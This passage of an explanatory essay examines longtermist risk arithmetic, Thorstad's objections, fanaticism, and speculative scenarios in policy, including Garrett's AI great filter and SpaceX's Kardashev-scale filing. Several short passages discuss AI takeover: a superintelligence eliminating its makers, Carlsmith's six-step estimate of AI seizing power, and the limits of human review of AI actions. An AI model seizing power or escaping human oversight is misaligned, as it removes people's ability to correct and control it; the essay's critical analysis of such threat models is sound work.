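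Thorstad objects that this treats the risk as a single event, when humanity faces it again in every century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach a millionth of a percentage point, r must be below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6.) Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, about 100,000 times higher. A seemingly tiny cut in the total risk may therefore require an enormous cut in every century's risk, and people today can't control the risk in most of those centuries.

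Later generations would have to cooperate too. Suppose the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century. If one generation runs a risk of one in ten, the next 100,000 generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each generation would also make sacrifices for safety that would mostly benefit people not yet born.

Thorstad's second point concerns dangers that a project does nothing about. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, two biosecurity researchers, had estimated in 2017 the value of a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that ten billion people could otherwise live for a million years, which is 10¹⁶ years of life. If the biological risk is 2 per cent a century, the top of their range, the programme saves

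0.02 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹²

years of life, at 12.5 cents each.

If the total risk from all causes is 20 per cent a century, though, people the programme saves from a pandemic may soon die in another catastrophe. Thorstad calculates that saving a year of life would then cost $50 even if the programme reduced biological risk in every future century, and $250 if it reduced that risk only in this one. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The biosecurity programme might still be worthwhile, but it would no longer be hundreds of times better than the alternatives.

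His third point is that a population need not grow to the largest size its surroundings could support. MacAskill has used a figure of 5 × 10¹⁶ people yet to be born on Earth to illustrate how large the future could be. But women in many countries now have fewer than two children on average, and demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project only 20 to 30 billion future births in total if the world average settles at 1.66. A population that shrinks by a fifth in each generation never totals more than five times its first generation, however long it lasts.

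Even if humanity settles space, the case for spending on extinction prevention depends on later risk staying low. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on health with spending it on preventing extinction, assuming that humanity would later spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction did more good if the later risk stayed below about 1.3 per cent a century. When Thorstad changed one assumption, so that settlers spend 1,000 years developing each new planet before moving on, the threshold fell to about 0.15 per cent a century.

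Birth rates, however, are a poor guide to the number of machine minds, which make up nearly all of Bostrom's total, because software can copy itself or be copied by its owners. Suppose a civilisation builds one Matrioshka brain around the Sun after ten centuries at 20 per cent risk per century. Its chance of surviving that long is 11 per cent, and cutting the first century's risk by a tenth raises this by about 0.27 percentage points. The machine could run 10²⁵ minds, about 10¹⁵ times today's population, so its first century alone would make the cut worth nearly three trillion centuries at today's population. Thorstad's gains are therefore small only if risk stays constant and the population makes no such jump.

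Thorstad accepts that digital minds could change the result, since designers could make them want to expand. One uncomfortable consequence, he points out, is that people who value huge digital populations might put the safety of those populations ahead of the wellbeing of future humans. He leaves readers to judge this consequence. His argument still shows that the number of minds a star could support isn't a forecast of how many there will be.

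### The dangerous-period reply

Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion usually argue that the risk won't stay constant. They say new technology has made this period unusually dangerous, but humanity may soon learn to control it and become much safer. This idea is often traced to Carl Sagan, and Thorstad uses Sagan's phrase "time of perils" for it. If they are right, surviving this century would be worth far more, because it might lead to a very long future.

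Let the danger last for N centuries at risk r, after which the risk falls permanently to q. The safe future is worth v(1 − q)/q when it begins. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q.

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. For a 10 per cent cut from a risk of 20 per cent, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, the parts are 0.036v and about 16v. (Thorstad's text gives the total as 160v, but his formula and table give 16v.)

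| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |
| One in a million | 16,000v | 2,700v | 0.5v |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the danger lasted 50 centuries, humanity would probably not survive to reach the safe future, whatever people do now. Thorstad compares humanity to someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they would do better to enjoy the time left.

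Thorstad considers three reasons to expect safety soon and finds none convincing. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad answers that neither explains how greater wisdom would reduce the risk so quickly or so far. For example, uniting the world might make governments care more about extinction, because they would be concerned with more people. China and India each already contain over 15 per cent of the world's population, and the United States about 4 per cent, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most about 25, much less than the argument needs.

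The second reason is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an economics researcher, modelled a society that spends more on safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption matters less to rich people and they have more to lose. In his model, risk can rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he objects that the risk in the model comes from consumption, while most people who expect a catastrophe worry about technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could direct one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety, though each country would prefer others to pay.

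The third reason is that settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars. Settling other stars might give more protection, but it would take many centuries, and the reply works only if the dangerous period is short.

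Thorstad sets aside the possibility that a superintelligence could end the danger by managing every other risk, because he thinks the issue is too complicated for one paper. This is a large gap, since many writers on advanced civilisations expect such machines, and one that provided lasting safety would cause the sharp fall in risk that the reply depends on.

A defender also doesn't have to show that safety is likely. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to the table's best case, two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million. That possibility alone makes a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk worth 160v, compared with 0.1v under constant risk. Thorstad's project that cuts the risk by a trillionth would then save 16 lives on average instead of a hundredth of one. His doubts about the dangerous period make a large gain less likely, but the average would fall back to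 his original figure only if they made such a gain extremely unlikely.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

By the same arithmetic, a one-in-10²⁰ chance of creating Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives is worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, so it would be better than saving everyone now alive. Many people find this absurd and call it fanaticism. Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, hold that a reasonable person may ignore probabilities that are small enough.

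The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism by showing what follows from rejecting it. Most people would prefer a 99 per cent chance of saving a million lives to a certainty of saving 1,000. Wilkinson repeats this trade, each time lowering the probability by a hundredth of its value and multiplying the number of lives by a thousand. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,300 steps the chance of saving anyone is less than one in ten billion. Anyone who still prefers the original certainty must say that one of the steps made things worse, or accept that a series of improvements can lead to something worse.

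Wilkinson's argument shows that every position here has a strange consequence, but not that fanaticism is the least strange position. Some people would rather reject one of the argument's small steps than accept fanaticism.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, and MacAskill offer a reply that doesn't require fanaticism. In their 2021 defence of longtermism, they argue that the probabilities may not be so tiny, at least for decisions a whole society makes. One of their examples is the search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s, which they estimate saved lives at an average cost of 14 cents each. A large impact was very unlikely, but few people would call the search fanatical.

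This reply also depends on how likely a long future is. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If he is right, a government that cuts this century's extinction risk by a percentage point isn't relying on a tiny chance, but a small donor who cuts it by a trillionth still is, unless many donors act together.

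### Not knowing the long-run effects

Another objection, which philosophers call cluelessness, is that nobody can tell which actions will make the distant future better. For example, a driver might accidentally kill the future founder of a world government or the founder's main opponent, and that government might turn out to be good or bad.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that such ignorance doesn't rule out action in every case. Some unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out on average. Humanity's continued existence is also a lasting and easily foreseen effect of preventing extinction. People can identify some of the dangers now and act on them without knowing what later generations will do.

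Thorstad answers that we may still be clueless about how much good this does. If experts overlooked repeated risk, background risk and population change, they have probably overlooked other things too. But the same doubt applies to his own models, because a missing factor could make the future worth more instead of less. The case for preventing extinction also depends on the future being good on balance. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, because most people think that present lives are worth living and an advanced civilisation could presumably do at least as well. If that civilisation's 10³⁸ minds were mostly miserable, though, every second of delay would prevent suffering on the same enormous scale.

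## Whether speculative scenarios can justify policy

Scenarios about advanced civilisations already appear in arguments about real decisions. Researchers have used them to call for AI regulation and lower greenhouse gas emissions, and SpaceX cited the Kardashev scale when it asked to launch a million satellites. These arguments don't rely on counting vast numbers of future lives, so the objections to such counts don't settle whether they are sound.

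### From a silent sky to AI regulation

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that the absence of visible aliens is a reason to regulate AI urgently. He assumes that other technical civilisations arise in our galaxy and develop AI early on. In his scenario, rival groups then use AI to start a catastrophic war, or a superintelligence gets rid of its makers. Living on several planets would protect a civilisation, but this takes longer than developing superintelligence. He concludes that most civilisations last only 100 to 200 years after they begin to use radio.

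Garrett checks this lifetime against Drake's equation. He multiplies the rate at which suitable planets form, about 0.1 a year, by an optimistic 0.1 for the chance that a planet produces a technical civilisation. The number of civilisations in the galaxy at any time is then

N = 0.01 × L,

where L is their average lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations, which fits the failure of searches so far. Garrett concludes that humanity needs strict global rules for AI and should hurry to settle other planets.

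However, the short lifetime comes from the assumption about AI, not from the silence, which also fits much longer lifetimes. The table uses Garrett's formula and treats the galaxy as a flat disc 100,000 light years wide. In the last column, the step from planet to civilisation is a million times less likely, since Garrett notes that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude below his.

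| Average lifetime | Civilisations now | Typical distance to the nearest | Civilisations now if they arise a million times less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2 | 31,000 light years | 0.000002 |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 4,400 light years | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 years | 10,000 | 440 light years | 0.01 |

Present searches could easily miss a hundred civilisations thousands of light years away, because radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time. In the last column, the galaxy is almost certainly empty whatever AI does.

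The silence of the sky is weak evidence that AI destroys civilisations. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys nearly all of them. If a silent sky is 99 per cent likely when this is true and 90 per cent likely when it is false, the silence raises that chance only to 10.9 per cent. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) offers an alternative explanation, in which civilisations die out from many ordinary dangers rather than one great one. Ten independent dangers that each destroy half of all civilisations would leave only about one in a thousand.

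One of Garrett's two kinds of disaster, in which a superintelligence kills its makers, also fails to explain the silence, because the superintelligence would still be there. The other, nuclear war, might destroy both the machines and their makers. Garrett himself notes that a postbiological civilisation would be well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. Ivliev accepts that AI is dangerous but expects any civilisation that survived the danger to send out quiet probes.

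His remedy, regulation, raises another problem. If AI destroys almost every civilisation, many of them presumably saw the danger and tried to regulate it. The better the theory explains the silence, the less reason it gives to expect regulation to work. Regulation may still be wise, but the case for it has to rest on what AI systems do on Earth, and if that case is convincing, the argument from alien civilisations is unnecessary.

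### Emissions, messages and hostile aliens

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts possible encounters into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. Aliens might help us solve our problems, need so much help that they became a nuisance, bring diseases, or accidentally release a dangerous AI of their own.

In one of the harmful scenarios, aliens who value all civilisations notice that humanity is expanding quickly and damaging its planet, and they destroy us before we can threaten others. They could detect this expansion from afar because greenhouse gases change the light Earth sends into space. Baum and colleagues concluded that this possibility gives humanity a reason to limit its emissions, though they acknowledged that other reasons may be much stronger.

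The advice follows only if such aliens exist, watch the Earth, judge us by our atmosphere and can attack. They must also be willing to change their minds, because light showing the rise in carbon dioxide is already on its way to them. Aliens 100 light years away now see the Earth of the 1920s, and over the next century they will see carbon dioxide rise whatever humanity does today. Baum and colleagues assigned no probabilities to their scenarios and said that a decision would require a proper risk analysis.

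The press was less careful. In August 2011 the *Guardian* ran a story about aliens who might destroy humanity to protect other civilisations, and called the paper a report for NASA. NASA had neither commissioned nor funded the paper. Domagal-Goldman, a postdoctoral researcher at NASA's headquarters, had listed the agency as his affiliation, which he later publicly called a mistake. Most readers therefore saw one striking scenario without the dozens of others in the paper.

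Baum and colleagues' advice on contacting aliens has more practical use, because somebody has to decide whether to send any messages. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message that included the numbers from one to ten and the structure of DNA. Baum and colleagues warn that hostile aliens could use such details to design a biological weapon, and they suggest starting with simple mathematics.

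Some people oppose sending any messages to alien civilisations. The astronomer Martin Ryle feared an attack, and the geographer Jared Diamond pointed to what humans have done to newly discovered peoples and apes. In 2015 a group that included Elon Musk and the writer David Brin called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent another message. No binding international rule required one, and two years later the organisation METI International went ahead and sent a message from Norway towards Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away.

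Its president, Douglas Vakoch, argues that staying silent does not protect us, because any aliens able to reach us could already have picked up our radio and television signals. Baum and colleagues write that aliens within 50 light years could watch our television programmes, but Garrett thinks that leaked signals like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars. If Garrett is right, a powerful message aimed at one star could reveal us to aliens who would otherwise not have noticed us.

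Neither supporters nor opponents of messaging other civilisations can estimate the chance of a hostile reply. Whatever that chance is, nobody can recall a message, and waiting a few decades would do little harm, since even a reply from Luyten's Star would take about 25 years. These facts favour delay and consultation, at least for a while, but they don't justify a permanent ban, because the same reasoning could keep humanity silent for ever.

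### The Kardashev scale as a company goal

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" and explains the Kardashev scale in a footnote. Capacity, a trade publication, quotes the same phrase from a statement on SpaceX's merger with Musk's AI company xAI. The statement also includes a promise to make "a sentient sun".

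The satellites would be a very small step. If each produced 100 kilowatts, which is generous for a single spacecraft, together they would produce 10¹¹ watts. The Sun's output is four thousand trillion times greater. On Sagan's decimal scale, the satellites would move humanity from about 0.7301 to 0.7303.

The Kardashev scale also gives no reason to take the step, because a civilisation's rank doesn't show whether its members live well. The practical case for the satellites would be just as strong if nobody had ever thought of Type II. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) bases that case on the demand for AI, the steady sunlight in orbit and the environmental harm of building on the ground.

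Amazon's satellite business, Amazon Leo (2026), petitioned the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application for a million satellites. Forrester (2026), in *Amazon Leo urges FCC to block Musk’s 1m satellite plan*, quotes its complaint that the application described "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and would take centuries to carry out. SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its usual deployment deadlines and the financial bond that backs them, which would have made it cheap to hold a licence for an unrealistic plan. SpaceX called Amazon's position contradictory for claiming both that the satellites would probably never fly and that they would crowd out competitors. The two claims are compatible if a licence for satellites that never fly discourages others from using the same orbits, though SpaceX said it sought no exclusive rights.

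SpaceX responded to concerns about crowding by calculating that its satellites would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, treating each orbit as a tube one kilometre wide. But this share is a poor measure of danger, because collisions depend on how often satellites cross paths and how reliably they steer.

The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX must launch one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX would then have to launch the last half million in two years, or nearly 700 a day. By comparison, SpaceX wrote in March 2026 that it had launched over 10,000 Starlink satellites in all. Astronomers objected that the satellites would spoil observations, but the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment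 were outside its jurisdiction.

SpaceX made similar claims to investors. Phillips (2026) reports in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* that the company named Type II status as a goal in its share prospectus and admitted that the plan relies on technologies that don't exist yet. The company also put the probability of an existential disaster at one if humanity stays on Earth. Over unlimited time, that is true of any risk that never falls to zero, so without a time limit the figure can't show that the danger is urgent. If the risk were one in 10,000 per century, Ord's estimate for all natural causes, disaster would be certain eventually but would take a million years on average.

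### When "if" turns into "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described this kind of reasoning in *If and Then* (2007), a criticism of ethical debates about nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules). A writer begins with a remote possibility, such as "if we could stop ageing", and by the second half of the sentence treats it as something on its way, without any new evidence. Anyone who doubts the research is then supposedly letting people die.

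Nordmann objects that such arguments waste ethical concern, which he considers scarce. They also shift the burden of proof. People who warned about climate change had to show that the warming was real before anyone discussed solutions, but sceptics about human enhancement have to explain why they aren't preparing for it. He adds that a technology can be consistent with the laws of nature and still be impossible for humans to build, a distinction that existence proofs like Dyson's can easily blur.

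One of his examples is the progress of brain implants, which let paralysed patients send a computer two bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. According to the minutes of a workshop, similar progress might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. Extending the trend doesn't give that date. If the rate had kept rising twentyfold every four years, it would have reached the speed of speech by about 2013, while adding 38 bits a minute every four years would have given only about 20 letters a minute in 2020.

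In 2023 two research teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too early but not absurd. Nordmann was right, though, that nobody was on the way to reading thoughts, since these implants decode the movements patients attempt when they try to speak.

AI is a harder case for Nordmann. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years because nobody could rule it out, and Nordmann criticised him for this. Nordmann was right that this isn't a good enough reason, since countless other things can't be ruled out either. But less than 20 years later AI was solving open problems in mathematics. A rule against discussing AI until it looked credible would have left little time to prepare.

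Other ethicists replied that society can't guide research if it discusses only what is likely to happen. The stakes matter as well as the likelihood, so an unlikely disaster can deserve more preparation than a probable nuisance. This reply is sound, but applying it requires at least a rough probability, which speculative scenarios often lack. The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technology from people who make clear how little they know, but he considers it exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. On his view, Baum and colleagues may explore what aliens might think of our atmosphere, but they can't derive a recommendation on emissions from it.

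Nordmann's claim about scarce attention is partly empirical. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it for AI in 2025, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People may therefore be able to worry about more risks at once than Nordmann thought. The experiments didn't measure research money or time in parliament, which are more clearly limited.

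### Why detailed stories mislead

Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more likely, but often makes it seem so. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, even though any future with both the invasion and the suspension is also one with the suspension.

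Long chains of assumptions hide the same problem. If a scenario needs six independent assumptions and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all of them hold is

0.8⁶ = 26%.

The aestivation hypothesis, for example, needs six assumptions about alien civilisations, several of them much less certain than that.

Assumptions often depend on each other, however. A civilisation that has solved its coordination problems is probably also better at defending its territory. If the first of six assumptions has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and each of the others has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 62 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance on its own, the combined chance could be anywhere from zero, if they never all hold at once, to 80 per cent, if they always hold or fail together. Anyone who multiplies probabilities should therefore estimate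 how likely each assumption is given the earlier ones.

In a 2021 report on the risk that AI systems seize power, Carlsmith divided the scenario into six steps, from the feasibility of advanced AI to a permanent loss of human control. He gave the steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The method lets a critic see which step to dispute. Doubling either of the 40 per cent figures would double the result.

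Splitting an event into many steps can also make it seem less likely than it is. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each stage, his chance was about 2 per cent, but he won. Yudkowsky called this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". People tend to forget that surviving one stage makes the next easier, and they rarely give any stage a chance close to 100 per cent. They may also overlook other routes to the same result. If three independent routes each have a 26 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 per cent.

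Yudkowsky has also warned against treating fiction as evidence. People who discuss AI often bring up *The Terminator*, if only to say that things won't happen that way, and the film still becomes the starting point for the discussion. Novelists choose endings that make good stories, so a hundred novels in which machines rebel are no evidence of how often machines would. The warning also applies to Yudkowsky's own story about fast humans and slow aliens, which can illustrate his argument about learning from very little data but isn't evidence that an escape like the humans' would work.

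### Who benefits from the scenarios

Some critics focus more on the people who promote these futures than on probabilities. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an article on the "TESCREAL bundle", their name for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements overlap in members, funders and ideas, and inherited much from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity through selective breeding.

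Gebru and Torres argue that dreams of a machine-run utopia lead people to fund artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task. They say this harms badly paid data workers, artists whose work companies use without permission, and groups that biased systems treat unfairly. They recommend building systems with a limited purpose instead, because engineers can't test a machine for safety if nobody has defined what it is for.

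Ozy Brennan replied in *Asterisk* magazine that the label joins groups that often disagree. Many effective altruists, for example, spend their money on malaria nets rather than the far future. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had already compared the idea of such a bundle to a conspiracy theory, and pointed to a long left-wing tradition of hope for technology. One example is Bernal, a communist whose space globes helped start this subject.

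The historical claim has some basis, since the biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" and led the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. A Dyson sphere would give off the same heat whatever its designer believed. Origins and funding matter more when nobody can check a claim directly, because they help explain why some scenarios receive money and attention while equally plausible ones don't. The point about testing doesn't depend on this history and applies to any general-purpose system now in use.

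The science journalist Adam Becker makes a related case in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that technology billionaires treat every problem as a technical one and that their promises of endless growth and escape from death suit their businesses. He also points out that Mars is a worse place to live than the Earth was just after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and argues that moving into space can't sustain exponential growth for long. The earlier figures support this last argument, since energy use growing at 3 per cent a year would match the Sun's whole output in about 1,000 years.

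A defender of Mars settlements could answer that a refuge doesn't need to be pleasant, only to survive whatever destroys life elsewhere. But it would have to keep running without supplies from Earth, and shelters on Earth might protect as many people for far less money. Becker's argument about growth is harder to answer, but it applies only to endless growth, and a civilisation could stop growing after reaching a much higher level of energy use than ours.

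### Policies that work in several futures

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour policies that help across many possible futures, so people can act without first agreeing on which future to expect. Examples include reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that new methods may appear quickly but firms and public services take decades to reorganise around them, which gives people time to respond.

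One objection to drastic steps such as restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies is that, if superintelligence is not close, they would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems for no benefit.

An invented example shows how a robust policy works. Each figure in the table is a loss to society, in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Loss if AI changes society slowly | Loss if it changes society suddenly |
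|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 100 |
| Monitoring and emergency plans | 2 | 40 |
| Control by a few licensed firms | 30 | 20 |

Monitoring has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of sudden change is between about 3 and 58 per cent, so people with very different forecasts could agree on it. But this range depends on how bad the sudden change would be. If all the losses in the last column were ten times larger, monitoring would be best only between about 0.3 and 12 per cent, and strict control would be best above that. Forecasts can be less precise when a policy is robust, but someone still has to judge how bad the worst cases are.

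Critics at the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied that AI isn't like electricity. Electricity couldn't do research or help firms reorganise, and people had taken up AI much faster than earlier technologies. If AI speeds up its own development, society might not get the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Events up to the end of 2026 partly support each side. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, where it can do nearly all the work, and this progress is much faster than the history of electricity would suggest. In laboratory science, Codreanu and colleagues found in a survey that many researchers' main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. SpaceX's satellites fit the same pattern. The FCC approved them in ten months, but its timetable allows seven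 years for the first and fourteen for the last. None of this shows how fast society would change if AI could also do most of the physical work.

### Uses that both sides accept

In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint article in *Asterisk* on what they could agree on without accepting each other's forecasts. They agreed that AI much more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow human intentions, and that AI should therefore not control critical systems. They also wanted AI companies to be transparent and governments to be able to follow what the companies are doing.

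Planners can also use a scenario to test a plan without believing the scenario will happen. In 2021, asteroid experts held an exercise about an imaginary asteroid due to hit central Europe six months after its discovery. They found a real gap in the defences, because no spacecraft could be ready in time to deflect it, and recommended earlier detection and the ability to launch at short notice.

The same method works for supervising fast machines. Suppose a company promises that a person will check every important action its AI takes, and each check takes ten minutes. At 20 actions a day, one person can do all the checks. At 1,000 a day, the checks take about 167 hours and need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The company can calculate how many actions a day would make its promise impossible to keep with the staff it has, without knowing whether a million-fold speed-up will ever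 be possible.

Extreme cases can also expose hidden assumptions. Dyson's plan for endless life seemed complete until Krauss and Starkman asked what would wake the beings from hibernation. Similarly, imagining a reply from an extraterrestrial civilisation shows that nobody has the authority to answer it. Baum and colleagues hoped their scenarios would train people to recognise patterns in a real encounter even if the details differed. Testing a plan against an extreme case can show that it would fail under certain conditions, but deciding how much to spend on fixing it still requires judging how likely those conditions are.
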